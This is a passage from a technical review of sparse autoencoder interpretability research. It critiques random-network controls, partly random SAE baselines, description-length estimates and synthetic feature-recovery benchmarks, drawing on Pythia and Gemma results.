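| Trained | 16 | Numbers in street addresses | 0.414 | 0.957 |
| Trained | 20 | Names of film actors | 0.639 | 0.900 |
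| Trained | 28 | Parts of "Procter & Gamble" | 0.423 | 0.713 |
| Control | 16 | No visible pattern | 0.583 | 0.472 |

Entropy alone doesn't measure abstraction, and Heap and colleagues don't claim it does. The control had consistently high entropy because its latents respond to tokens at random. A latent can also have low entropy and still depend on context. One trained latent at layer 8 has an entropy of only 0.057 because it is active almost entirely on "you", but according to its description, the reader is usually receiving advice. If this is accurate, a table of tokens could not reproduce the latent.

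Entropy and the auto-interpretability score are more informative together. Heap and colleagues found that in the random networks, the more tokens a latent responds to, the worse its description predicts its activations. Of the ten printed latents from the network with trained embeddings, the five with the lowest entropy all score at least 0.917, and the other five score between 0.620 and 0.833. The relationship was weaker in the trained network because some of its latents responded to many different tokens and still had accurate descriptions.

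This connects the random control to description length. With a vocabulary of about 50,000, naming one token takes 15.6 bits, so listing 40 unrelated tokens takes about 624 bits. A short phrase can replace the list only if the tokens have something in common. If a latent has high entropy and a high score, such a phrase exists. Nine of the 16 trained latents have an entropy above 0.4, and their average AUROC is 0.80. The control's latents have similar entropies, but their average AUROC is 0.49. None of the ten latents from the random network reaches an entropy of 0.4.

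An average auto-interpretability score hides this difference because it counts a one-word description as much as one that identifies a pattern. The average may even penalize a trained network, because its deeper latents are harder to describe.

Bad descriptions can also score well. The explainer's description of the "hand" latent in the table refers to body parts and objects held in the hand, although most of the passages use the phrase "on the other hand". Another latent from the same layer responds to the ending of "haunted", "vaunted" and "undaunted". Its description gives the token as "ol", yet its AUROC is 0.926. The scorer may be able to detect that the same token is marked in several passages without much help from the description.

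The opposite happened with the Procter & Gamble latent. All five of its printed passages concern that company, but the explainer's description was of short word fragments, and the AUROC was 0.713. A trained latent with an obvious subject scored well below a random network's latent whose description was wrong. These are single cases, but an average over 100 latents mixes such errors with real differences between the networks.

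### Why random weights preserve sparse structure

Heap and colleagues propose two possible causes but do not determine which is responsible. The input may already be sparse and a random network may preserve that sparsity, or a random network may make its input sparser.

The first possibility follows from the equation behind SAEs. Suppose an input x is a weighted sum of directions, the columns of a matrix D, with mostly zero weights z. Multiplying by any matrix W gives:

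x = Dz

Wx = W(Dz) = (WD)z

The directions are now the columns of WD, but z is unchanged, so the description is just as sparse. This holds whether or not W is learned. An SAE can recover z only if the new directions remain distinguishable. They usually do when W is a large random matrix, because such matrices roughly preserve the angles between vectors.

The equation does not hold for a nonlinear function. If a layer turns one part of the input into 2 and another into −1, ReLU applied to the sum gives 1, while ReLU applied to each part separately gives 2 + 0 = 2. The important exception is when only one part is active, at a fixed strength, because any function then sends it to one fixed output. A token's embedding is such a part. A random MLP block maps the embedding of "papers" to the same output every time, so the output still identifies the token.

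This explains the pattern across the five versions better than superposition alone. In the trained network and all three random ones, a given token always enters as the same vector. The control is the only version where it doesn't, and the only one that scored at chance. Attention mixes in other tokens, but the residual stream also carries each token's embedding forward directly, so an SAE on a random network could score well just by assigning latents to common tokens.

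Dictionary size is probably not the main explanation for the effect of model size, although the larger models had larger SAEs. With 64 latents per dimension, the SAEs for Pythia-70M had 32,768 latents, fewer than the number of tokens in the vocabulary, while those for Pythia-6.9B had about five for every token. Heap and colleagues suggest that latents become more specific as SAEs grow. But in their own experiments, scores stayed stable in the 160M model as the dictionary grew from 12,288 to 98,304 latents, and the SAE with 4,096 latents on Pythia-1B scored about as well as one with 131,072. A few thousand tokens make up most ordinary text, so a small dictionary may already be enough.

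Heap and colleagues used artificial data with known feature directions to test whether random networks can also create sparse structure. They placed 512 features in 256 dimensions, with about five active at a time, and trained SAEs with different sparsity penalties. With mid-range penalties, the SAEs recovered the true directions almost perfectly. They then passed the data through a random MLP with one hidden layer and trained new SAEs on its output. For comparison, they did the same with Gaussian noise that had the same mean and standard deviation.

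Before the MLP, the SAEs needed much less activity to reconstruct the structured data than the noise at the same explained variance. After the MLP, the difference was small, because the random MLP had made even the noise relatively easy to reconstruct sparsely. If this also happened in a whole transformer, a sparse reconstruction would be very poor evidence that the network represents separate features, since the reconstruction could be sparse even if the input contained no separate features.

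With the same procedure, the SAEs' advantage over Gaussian noise was smaller on GloVe, an older set of word vectors for 400,000 words, than on the artificial data. Passing either the word vectors or the noise through a random MLP again made sparse reconstruction easier. Superposition in word vectors therefore seems a weaker explanation than it did from the artificial data alone.

Each word appears only once in the GloVe dataset, so the test lacks the repetition that makes SAEs more likely to give common tokens their own latents. The full-size experiments don't settle the second explanation either, because the control combined noise with trained weights, the random networks received real text, and no version combined random weights with fresh noise. That combination would have shown directly whether a random transformer makes unstructured input sparse.

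### Three results in the other direction

Bricken and colleagues had tried a random network in 2023 and reached a conclusion more favourable to SAEs. They trained a dictionary on their one-layer transformer with random weights and found many latents for single tokens, such as "span", "file" and "nature". Other latents were active in seemingly arbitrary parts of code or LaTeX documents, and the researchers could not find sensible descriptions for these. Heap and colleagues acknowledge that auto-interpretability scores separated that random network from the trained one effectively.

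Both studies found that random networks give many latents for single tokens and few that are more complex, but they disagree about whether the average score shows this. Model size may be part of the reason, since the gap was also wider in Pythia-70M than in Pythia-6.9B. The location of the SAE may also matter. Bricken and colleagues trained theirs inside the MLP block, where every token's vector has passed through random weights and a nonlinear function, while Heap and colleagues used the residual stream, which contains the embedding itself.

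The second result is from 2024, when Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs on transformers that process records of board games. For chess, SAEs on trained networks extracted meaningful structure considerably better than SAEs on random ones. Heap and colleagues reply that games differ from language because a rare word such as "serendipitous" is both sparse and meaningful, while a useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not be rare.

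That reply is plausible, but the measure could explain the result equally well. A chess position depends on the whole sequence of moves, so a latent that identifies only the latest token carries little information about it. A random network has not learned to track the position, so any score that requires latents to match the board would distinguish it from a trained network. A language test that required the same use of context might do so too.

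The third result is the hardest to attribute to size or data. In *SAEBench*'s test on Pythia-1B, one of the models that Heap and colleagues used, SAEs for the trained network scored well above SAEs for a random network on all but one metric. Pythia-1B processes ordinary language and is large enough that fuzzing scores were similar for the trained and random versions. The choice of metric is the best remaining explanation, although the two studies may also have trained their SAEs differently.

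Some of the gap between trained and random networks in *SAEBench* is almost guaranteed by the choice of tests. A causal editing test such as RAVEL needs a network that has learned facts like which country Paris is in, and a random network has learned none for an SAE to find. Sparse probing has a milder version of the same problem, because concepts that depend on context will be harder to read from a random network's activations by any method. A large gap shows that the metric depends on learning, but not that the SAE correctly divided up what the network learned, since an ordinary probe on the raw activations might have an equally large gap.

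These findings seem to conflict mainly because they rely on different metrics, though size and data matter too. They are all compatible with the account that random networks preserve information about tokens, trained networks add information about context, and a score separates the two to the extent that it requires context. The corrections for token identity described in the previous section would test this account directly. If a detection test used the same tokens in its activating and non-activating passages, the scores of the latents for "record" and "trainers" should fall to about 0.5, while the score of the latent for numbers in addresses should not.

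### What a random network is a control for

An SAE can score highly on a random network by finding structure that is really there. The activations of the step 0 network do identify the token "trainers", and the latent describes this correctly. Heap and colleagues accept that a random network can be said to perform a simple computation, preserving or amplifying the sparse structure of its input, and that SAEs may interpret this computation faithfully. On this view, a random network is a poor test of whether SAEs work, because its activations already contain structure.

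But if, as this defence holds, an SAE faithfully describes whatever structure is already in the text, finding a latent in a trained network no longer shows that the network computes anything with the corresponding property. Chughtai and Bushnaq argue more generally in *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* (2025) that methods which decompose activations in isolation may find features of the activations that the model does not use.

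The "trainers" latent in a random network can be accurate, sparse and easy to describe, even though no later layer has learned to use it. A similar latent in a trained network might affect thousands of predictions or none. We can tell which by deleting the latent and observing the output, as Bricken and colleagues did, but not from auto-interpretability or explained variance.

The random control is a serious problem for anyone who uses interpretability scores to claim that an SAE's parts are concepts the network learned. Fuzzing scores for Pythia-6.9B don't support that claim at all, because SAEs trained on random networks get similar scores. The control doesn't weaken the claim that an SAE describes activations with a few understandable parts.

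Claims about compression fare no better. Heap and colleagues used the same L0 and dictionary size for all five versions, so the earlier bound gives the same code length for each. For Pythia-6.9B, at 7 bits per strength, it is:

32 × (7 + log₂ 262,144) = 32 × 25 = 800 bits per token

The error was the only measure that could have favoured the trained network, and it was similar for the random networks. So on these measures, an SAE compresses a random network about as well as a trained one. A code shorter than the raw activations is real compression, but it isn't evidence of what training did.

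The SAE's code is also far from the simplest description of a random network. A short program and a random seed can generate all the weights at step 0. Together with the text, they determine every activation exactly, without a dictionary of 262,144 parts. No such short program is known for a trained network, so the dictionary may be more valuable there, but its L0 and explained variance don't measure that value.

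*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) places these results in a wider argument that interpretability has failures similar to one in neuroscience, and that researchers should treat their explanations as statistical and causal claims, which need testing against alternatives. The title refers to an experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people. A standard analysis found apparent brain activity because it tested thousands of small regions without correcting for the number of tests.

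The analogy only partly fits the SAE results. A dead salmon has no thoughts to detect, so the activity in the scan was a false alarm, but a random transformer's activations do contain information about the text. The control is closer to the salmon because its activations contain no such information, and its auto-interpretability score, measured by fuzzing, correctly stayed at chance. The mistake was to attribute a real pattern to the network's training when the text and the architecture were enough to produce it.

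Better statistics alone would not correct that mistake. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that the salmon study's problem had a simple remedy, correcting for multiple comparisons, but that interpretability has a deeper problem. For many common questions, the record of a network's computations fits more than one explanation. The "trainers" latent is a small example. A token table, an SAE latent and the random weights all account for the same activity, and scoring more latents would not identify one of them as correct.

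Transcoders need the random control as much as SAEs do. A transcoder predicts an MLP block's output from its input and so describes a computation, but a random MLP block also computes something. When the context makes no difference, the block sends each token's vector to a fixed output, and a transcoder could learn this mapping with one latent per token. Its latents could be sparse, accurate and easy to name, although the block had learned nothing. A transcoder's scores should therefore again take account of how much of each latent's activity the current token explains.

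## Dictionaries whose directions or triggers are fixed at random

Randomizing a network's weights changes its activations, so an SAE trained on a random network is fitted to different data. Korznikov and colleagues avoid this by keeping the trained network and fixing part of the SAE at random values. The fully trained SAE and its baselines are then fitted to the same activations, so any difference in their scores comes from which parts of each SAE were trained.

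Like Heap and colleagues, Korznikov and colleagues narrowed their conclusion between versions. In the first version's abstract, they concluded that current SAEs "do not reliably decompose" a model's internal mechanisms. In the abstract for ICML 2026, they conclude only that current metrics aren't enough to certify that an SAE has learned meaningful features. A comparison of scores can support this newer claim because it is about the metrics.

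### What each baseline can still learn

Two of the baselines restrict the decoder, which sets the latents' directions, and one restricts the encoder, which sets their triggers:

- **Frozen Decoder.** The directions start as random vectors and never change. Training still fits the encoder, which can learn when each direction is useful.
- **Soft-Frozen Decoder.** The directions can move, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random start, which means staying within 37 degrees of it. After every training step, the procedure pulls back any direction that has gone too far. The encoder is free to learn.
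- **Frozen Encoder.** The encoder's weights stay random. Training fits the decoder and the threshold that each latent's activity has to pass.

The researchers drew the random vectors in two ways. Uniform vectors are equally likely to point in any direction. For covariance-matched vectors, they estimated from 100,000 tokens how the coordinates of real activations vary together, then drew random vectors whose coordinates vary together in the same way. Their main results use whichever method worked better for each baseline: covariance matching for the Frozen Decoder and uniform vectors for the other two.

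Most of the experiments use the residual stream at layer 12 of the 26-layer model Gemma-2-2B. The researchers repeated them at layer 19 of Gemma and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B. Every SAE has 32 latents per dimension, or 73,728 for Gemma and 131,072 for Llama. Training each one on 500 million tokens of web text took about 12 hours on one GPU. Within each comparison, the SAEs trained on the same data in the same order, with the same settings.

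These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma with an L0 of 160. Each figure is an average over three random seeds, followed by the standard deviation where it is at least 0.005:

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 ± 0.026 | 0.849 ± 0.025 | 0.720 ± 0.049 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 ± 0.035 | 0.723 ± 0.031 | 0.728 ± 0.038 |
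| Frozen Decoder, covariance-matched | 0.570 | 0.692 ± 0.014 | 0.797 ± 0.014 | 0.554 ± 0.028 |
| Frozen Decoder, uniform | 0.430 | 0.669 ± 0.010 | 0.768 ± 0.013 | 0.562 ± 0.027 |
| Frozen Encoder, uniform | 0.475 | 0.638 ± 0.013 | 0.731 ± 0.013 | 0.641 ± 0.027 |
| Frozen Encoder, covariance-matched | 0.112 | 0.609 ± 0.010 | 0.682 ± 0.008 | 0.400 ± 0.039 |

The Soft-Frozen SAE lost little explained variance and matched the trained SAE on causal editing. It also explained about as much variance as a fully trained SAE of the older ReLU type. The other baselines lost much more explained variance, though some came close to the trained SAE on probing. JumpReLU and TopK SAEs showed a broadly similar pattern.

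### The headline comparisons

The abstract compares the baselines with trained SAEs on auto-interpretability (0.87 for the baselines against 0.90 for trained SAEs), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). The baseline scores come from two different baselines, and neither achieved all three. The Soft-Frozen Decoder scored 0.87 on auto-interpretability (0.88 in the body of the paper) and 0.73 on editing, but 0.66 on probing. The covariance-matched Frozen Decoder came closest to the trained SAE on probing, with 0.69, but scored only 0.55 on editing.

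Picking the best baseline for each test is a reasonable way to check whether any partly random SAE can reach a given score, but it doesn't show that a partly random SAE is as good as a trained one overall.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested whether the trained SAEs scored significantly higher than the baselines, with 30 comparisons for each measure (two SAE types, three layers and five baselines). The trained SAEs scored significantly higher in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 on probing with one latent and 20 on causal editing. The paper describes roughly a quarter of the probing and editing comparisons as not significant, but these counts give 19 of 60, or nearly a third.

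Training had a smaller advantage over the Soft-Frozen Decoder than over the fully frozen baselines. Against the Soft-Frozen Decoder, it won significantly in two of six comparisons on probing and none of six on editing. Against the fully frozen baselines, it won in 19 of 24 on probing and 20 of 24 on editing. One of those baselines, a covariance-matched JumpReLU SAE for Llama, was easy to beat because it failed to train, explaining none of the variance and scoring exactly 0.5 on probing.

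With three seeds, a real difference can also fail to reach significance. In Llama, for example, the trained BatchTopK SAE scored 0.766 on probing and the uniform Frozen Decoder 0.709, but the difference was not significant. The auto-interpretability scores come from a single run, so there is no estimate of how much they would vary.

The seed can make a large difference to how well an SAE's directions steer a model. *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) steered an astronomy model with directions from 15 SAEs. All 15 did better than a random direction of the same size, which scored 13.4%. But changing only the seed, with dictionary size and sparsity fixed, moved the score by up to 18.4 percentage points.

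A further problem with RAVEL, the causal editing test, is that at two of the three layers even the trained SAEs did little better than an edit that changes nothing. The score averages how often an edit changes the intended attribute and how often it leaves the others alone, so an edit that changes nothing would score 0 on the first, 1 on the second and 0.5 overall. At layer 19 of Gemma and in Llama, the trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53. A survey of the field, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), therefore treats layer 12 as the informative comparison. There, the trained SAEs scored significantly higher than every fully frozen baseline, but not significantly higher than either Soft-Frozen one.

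### Scores that never use the decoder

Auto-interpretability and sparse probing depend only on when each latent is active and how strongly, and the encoder determines both. Replacing every direction in a finished SAE's decoder with a new random vector would change neither score. The good results of the Frozen and Soft-Frozen Decoders therefore show that these tests reveal little about directions. They aren't evidence that random triggers are enough, because both methods have trained encoders.

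The Frozen Encoder is the better control for these two scores, and it did noticeably worse. Korznikov and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini describe 200 latents from each SAE and use each description to predict which of 100 passages activate the latent. The trained SAE's latents scored 0.90 on average, while only about 30% of the Frozen Encoder's scored above 0.7. On probing, where guessing gives 0.5, the Frozen Encoder achieved 62% of the trained SAE's improvement over chance, compared with 87% for the covariance-matched Frozen Decoder.

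Explained variance and causal editing depend on the decoder, and the Frozen Decoder scored far below the trained SAE on both. Its editing score of 0.55 is only slightly better than doing nothing. So at layer 12, training made a clear difference whenever the baseline fully randomised the half of the SAE that the score depends on.

Even so, random triggers work surprisingly well. Some of the Frozen Encoder's best latents had coherent descriptions. One likely reason is that similar pieces of text produce similar activations. If one activation lies far along a random direction, the others probably do too, and a high threshold then separates them from everything else. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Bolukbasi and colleagues reported in 2021 that the passages that most strongly activate random directions show coherent patterns about as often as those that most strongly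 activate trained neurons.

A large dictionary also helps with probing because, as Korznikov and colleagues point out, some of its tens of thousands of latents will correlate with a concept by chance. Good probing results don't require training an SAE. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) built a dictionary of 16,000 concepts directly from a model's unembedding matrix, the weights that turn its final activations into predictions. This dictionary kept 92% to 100% of a trained SAE's above-chance accuracy. Unlike a random dictionary, it draws on what the model learned.

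Korznikov and colleagues used a probe with five latents instead of one to address the objection that SAE latents may be meaningful in groups even if a single latent is no better than a random one. The best baseline scored between 3.0% and 7.9% below the trained SAE, which they call only marginally weaker evidence of a meaningful decomposition.

The same gaps look larger as error rates. At layer 19, the trained BatchTopK SAE's probe was wrong 10.0% of the time and the best baseline's 17.1%. At layer 12, the Soft-Frozen SAE made nearly twice as many errors as the trained one, 27.7% against 15.1%. One of the paper's captions describes the wider gaps as a sign that learned latents combine better. The five-latent results therefore give the defence some support, though they don't show that the groups match features the network uses.

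### How much a soft-frozen direction can learn

The Soft-Frozen Decoder is the only baseline that matched training on causal editing, so the argument depends heavily on how random its directions really are. Korznikov and colleagues give a geometric reason to think that they can't represent real features. Suppose a feature has some fixed direction in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions. A soft-frozen latent can match it exactly only if the latent's random start already has a cosine of at least 0.8 with it. For one random vector, the chance of that is at most:

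exp(−nτ²/2) = exp(−2,304 × 0.8² / 2) ≈ 6 × 10⁻³²¹

Here n is the number of dimensions and τ is the required cosine. Multiplying by 73,728 latents gives at most about 5 × 10⁻³¹⁶, so no latent will match the feature exactly. The paper concludes that the baseline must work by combining nearly fixed random directions with "vanishingly small adjustments".

This bound is correct, but a latent can carry a lot of information about a feature without matching it. Any direction at the limit has the form:

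d = 0.8r + 0.6u

The vector r is the random start, and u is a unit vector perpendicular to r that training can otherwise set freely. In 2,304 dimensions, a given feature is almost perpendicular to r, so training can point u almost exactly at the feature. The latent's cosine with the feature is then about 0.6, some 30 times the typical cosine of about 0.02 between two random directions.

Several latents together can match a feature better than one can. If four equally active latents lean towards the same feature, their learned parts add up, while their random parts point in different directions and partly cancel. The sum has a cosine of 0.83 with the feature. With ten latents the cosine is 0.92, and an SAE with an L0 of 160 has enough active latents to use ten for one feature. This would explain how a dictionary in which no latent matches a feature can still be used to edit one cleanly. The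 paper doesn't establish that training combines latents in this way. Comparing the learned parts with the directions of a fully trained SAE would test this directly.

Korznikov and colleagues did tighten the limit to 0.90 and 0.95. They emphasise that probing and editing scores stayed fairly stable while explained variance fell. But even at 0.95, the learned part of a direction can have a length of 0.31, which is still about 15 times the typical chance cosine. The effect of this remaining freedom becomes clear when the uniform Frozen Decoder, which has none, joins the comparison:

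| Minimum cosine with random start | Largest learned part | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit (fully trained) | 1.00 | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 1.00 (Frozen Decoder) | 0 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |

Letting the directions move by up to 18 degrees (a cosine limit of 0.95) raises explained variance by 0.26, and removing the limit adds another 0.16. For causal editing, the same two changes add 0.12 and 0.04. A small amount of learning therefore produces most of the improvement on both scores that depend on directions, so the Soft-Frozen SAE's results are weak evidence about what random directions can do. Probing doesn't show this pattern, as expected, because its score doesn't use the decoder.

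The covariance-matched vectors aren't purely random either, because they tend to point towards the directions along which real activations vary most. If one direction accounted for half the variance, half of the covariance-matched vectors would have a cosine above about 0.56 with it, ignoring sign. Matching the covariance raised the Frozen Decoder's explained variance from 0.430 to 0.570, but lowered the Frozen Encoder's from 0.475 to 0.112, perhaps because too many latents were responding to the same few directions.

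### The lazy-training hypothesis

The Soft-Frozen baseline came from an observation by Korznikov and colleagues about ordinary SAEs. After 5% of its training, a JumpReLU SAE had reached an explained variance of 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end, but most of its directions were still close to their random starting points. After 10% of training, explained variance was 0.82, and the cosines between the directions and their starting points were concentrated near 0.8.

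They suggest that SAEs may be in a lazy training regime. The term comes from work on large neural networks, which can sometimes fit their data while each weight hardly moves, because many small changes add up. An SAE trained this way would reconstruct activations well without discovering new directions. The researchers present this as an unconfirmed hypothesis.

The observation covers only the first tenth of training. At a cosine of 0.8, 36% of a direction's squared length is also new, which is more than a tiny change. Reconstruction kept improving in the slow phase that followed, with unexplained variance falling by almost a third, from 20% at 5% of training to 14% at the end. The Soft-Frozen JumpReLU SAE finished training with an explained variance of 0.79, about where the unrestricted one was after 5%. This fits an account in which an SAE gets most of its reconstruction from small movements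 early on but needs larger movements to improve further.

*Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* supports the first half of that account. It compared the similarity of directions between SAEs trained from different seeds with the similarity between random dictionaries. When compute was limited, reconstruction could appear to have converged while the similarity between SAEs was still within 1.5% of the random value. A good reconstruction score is therefore not a reliable sign that the directions have converged.

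### The cost in bits

Korznikov and colleagues don't measure description length, but their results are enough for a rough calculation. With 7 bits for each active latent's strength, the bound from Ayonrinde and colleagues gives:

160 × (7 + log₂ 73,728) = 160 × (7 + 16.2) ≈ 3,700 bits per token

The bound on bits is the same for every SAE in the comparison, but the SAEs differ in how accurately they reconstruct the activations. The trained SAE leaves 15% of the variance unexplained, the Soft-Frozen SAE 21%, and the covariance-matched Frozen Decoder 43%. Training clearly improves compression, but probing and auto-interpretability scores show almost no sign of an advantage this large.

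It is also possible to compare each SAE with a code that uses no learned dictionary. Leaving out the order in which the sender lists the active latents reduces the SAEs' cost to about 2,760 bits. A dense code, which describes all 2,304 dimensions roughly, needs at most 2,304 × ½ log₂(1/unexplained share) bits to achieve the same error:

| SAE | Unexplained variance | Bits for the SAE's code | Most bits a dense code needs |
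|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 14.8% | 2,760 | 3,180 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 21.5% | 2,760 | 2,560 |
| Frozen Decoder, covariance-matched | 43.0% | 2,760 | 1,400 |
| Frozen Encoder, uniform | 52.5% | 2,760 | 1,070 |

Only the trained SAE has a shorter code than the dense limit, by 13%. The Frozen Decoder's code is about twice as long as a dense code with the same error, and identifying its active latents alone takes 1,640 bits. By this measure, a dictionary of random directions doesn't compress the activations.

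These figures depend on the code. With 5 bits per strength instead of 7, the Soft-Frozen SAE would also fall below its limit, and giving common latents shorter names would reduce the bits every SAE needs. The dense limit also assumes equal variance in every dimension, which is the worst case, so the trained SAE's 13% lead could easily disappear.

The one real advantage of a random dictionary is that its decoder takes very few bits to send. The receiver can regenerate uniform directions from a short random seed, and covariance-matched ones from a seed and the covariance matrix. The trained decoder has about 170 million weights, which at 8 bits each come to 1.4 billion bits, or 2.7 bits per token over the 500 million training tokens.

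The number of bits needed to describe the trained decoder could matter on a short text. Reducing the Frozen Decoder's error to the trained SAE's level would take at most another 1,770 bits per token, so the trained decoder needs at least about 770,000 tokens to save as many bits as its description takes. On the amounts of text that researchers normally use, the length of that description is negligible.

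### Other tests with random dictionaries

A search of work up to October 2026 found no independent replication of all three baselines, but several studies have run related controls. Most of them found a clearer difference between trained and random dictionaries.

The earliest example came two years before, when Makelov and colleagues, in their study of the IOI task, trained SAEs with frozen random decoders on IOI sentences. They let each edit change only a few latents, usually two, four or six. The frozen-decoder SAEs did much worse than ordinary SAEs trained on the same sentences.

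The limit on the number of latents probably explains the difference from RAVEL, which learns which latents to copy and can choose many. Imperfect directions can add up to a good edit when there are many of them, but not when there are only two or four. In the same experiment, however, the frozen-decoder SAEs did about as well as ordinary SAEs trained on general web text, the kind researchers usually use.

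Yang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching*, tested a random dictionary on matching items across systems that describe the same things differently, such as a theorem written for two proof assistants or a category in two databases. They ran each item through Gemma-2-9B, recorded which of an SAE's 131,072 latents were active, gave rare latents more weight, and ranked the items in the other system by how similar their patterns were. An item scores 1 if its correct match ranks first, ½ if it ranks second, and so on, and the reported score is the average over all items.

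The random dictionary had the same size, sparsity and weighting as the trained SAE but scored lower on every task. In matching theorems from Lean 4 to Metamath, it scored 0.146 and the SAE scored 0.661. The scores were closer in matching categories between two knowledge databases, NELL and DBpedia, at 0.901 and 0.976. The random dictionary also did worse than the model's raw activations on every task. Without the extra weight for rare latents, the trained SAE usually did worse than the raw activations too. A test can therefore fail to show the value of learned latents if it uses them in the wrong way.

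The results for images were less clear. Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs for CLIP, a model that links images with text, with SAEs whose weights were entirely random. For latents that were rarely active, they looked at images that produced different activation strengths. Some trained latents at layers 3 and 9 showed clearer concepts than the random ones, while many at layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous. They judged the latents by eye and did not score them.

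### Using the baselines on a new architecture

Korznikov and colleagues recommend the following steps for anyone who cites standard metrics as evidence that a new kind of SAE learns meaningful features:

1. Train all three baselines on the same data and with the same settings as the new SAE. Use covariance-matched vectors for the Frozen Decoder and uniform vectors for the other two.
2. Score the new SAE and the baselines on every metric that supports the claim.
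3. Repeat with several seeds where possible, to check that the gaps are stable.
4. Interpret the gap on each metric separately, instead of looking for a single pass or fail.

With three seeds, this means training 12 SAEs for each layer and sparsity level. The original experiments took 12 hours per SAE, so these 12 would take 144 hours on one GPU. That is a lot of compute for a small research group, but little compared with training a large collection of SAEs that turns out to be no better than its baselines.

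The fourth step matters most because the meaning of a gap depends on the baseline. For auto-interpretability and probing, the Frozen Encoder should count for more than the other two because only it has random triggers. For explained variance and causal editing, the uniform Frozen Decoder is the cleanest test of whether learned directions help. The Soft-Frozen Decoder is a narrower test of how far directions have to move from their starting points to achieve a given score.

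The researchers suggest that the same protocol could apply to transcoders and to crosscoders, which use one set of latents for several layers. They have not tested either and don't claim that the gaps would be similar.

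## Tests with known answers, and how reliable the scores are

When a learned dictionary scores no better than a random one, either the dictionary is poor or the score doesn't measure what makes it better. Researchers can distinguish these explanations with synthetic data. They choose the feature directions, generate artificial activations from them, and check whether an SAE recovers those directions. They can't run this check on a real language model because nobody knows its true features.

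### Recovering 3,200 known features

Korznikov and colleagues drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space to serve as features. Each artificial activation was a sum of about 20 of these features, with strengths close to 1, and each feature was active independently of the others. They trained four types of SAE on this data: TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka. A Matryoshka SAE also trains nested parts of its dictionary to each reconstruct the activation on its own, which encourages the smallest part to hold the most general latents. All four SAEs had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, matching the data.

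In one version of the data, each feature was active on 0.625% of samples. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. With BatchTopK, only three of the 3,200 features matched the direction of a latent with a cosine above 0.8. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features.

In the other version, feature frequencies had a long tail, ranging from about one sample in 16 to one in 316,000. All four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most frequent. The abstract of the paper's first version included the claim that SAEs recover 9% of true features, but the current abstract limits the claim to three of the four types.

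These percentages give equal weight to a feature active once in 316,000 samples and one active once in 16. Under the long-tailed distribution, the most frequent 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activity, and the most frequent 43% account for nearly 99%. If TopK recovered exactly the most frequent features, it found the directions behind almost all of this activity. The missing features could still matter to someone looking for a rare concept, but "43% recovered" greatly understates how complete the dictionary is for typical activations.

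The result for explained variance is clearer. In this setting, a decomposition can score 67% whether it recovers almost every feature or almost none, so the score doesn't indicate how many features were recovered.

### Does a language model look like this?

Korznikov and colleagues acknowledge that real features are correlated, and argue that a more realistic test would only be harder. Adding correlations may make the test harder, but their data is also unrealistically crowded, which makes it harder to decompose than a language model.

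They chose 32 features per dimension to match the width of the SAEs that researchers use in practice. But how much directions overlap depends far more on the number of dimensions than on this ratio. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, give the exact distribution for N random directions in D dimensions. The probability that a direction's closest neighbour has a cosine of at most x with it, ignoring sign, is:

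P(closest cosine ≤ x) = F(x²)^(N−1)

F is the cumulative distribution of the squared cosine between two random directions, a Beta distribution with parameters ½ and (D−1)/2. For 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions, the cosine between a direction and its closest neighbour averages about 0.36. At the same ratio of 32 directions per dimension, the average in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions is about 0.09. Gemma would need around 10⁷⁰ features to be as crowded as the synthetic data.

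Crowding also makes it hard to tell which features are active. Suppose an encoder has the true directions and measures each feature by projecting the activation onto its direction. If 20 features are active at strength 1, their overlap adds noise with a standard deviation of √(20/100), or 0.45, to every reading. About 40 inactive features would have readings above 1, and only about seven of the 20 highest readings would belong to active features.

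A dictionary can also reconstruct well in such a space without containing any true features. The closest of 3,200 random directions typically has a cosine of about 0.35 with a given vector, so subtracting the vector's projection onto it removes about 12% of the squared length. Repeating this 20 times would remove more than 90% if each match were equally good. An ordinary SAE selects its latents all at once, so it reconstructs less well, but 67% is not a surprising score for a dictionary of wrong directions.

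TopK's success may not carry over to language models either. Korznikov and colleagues attribute it to TopK's strict limit on the number of active latents in each sample, which leaves less room for alternative solutions. They call its advantage an artifact of the simplified setup, because TopK's frozen baselines remained competitive with the trained version on real activations. The experiment therefore shows that an SAE can reconstruct its inputs well while recovering few of the true features, but the 7% to 9% recovery rate is not an estimate of how many features an SAE recovers from a language model.

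### SynthSAEBench

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built a larger and more structured test. Their standard dataset has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at once. The cosine between a feature and its closest neighbour averages about 0.15, which they estimate is similar to the overlap among a billion features in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B. By the same calculation as before, about 30 of the 34 highest readings would belong to active features.

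The features also depend on each other. Two thirds of them belong to 128 trees, in which a feature can be active only if its parent is. For example, "golden retriever" would require "dog", which would require "animal". Features with the same parent are never active together, and weaker correlations link features across the whole dataset. Features are active in between 0.05% and 40% of samples, so even the rarest should be active about 100,000 times in the 200 million training samples.

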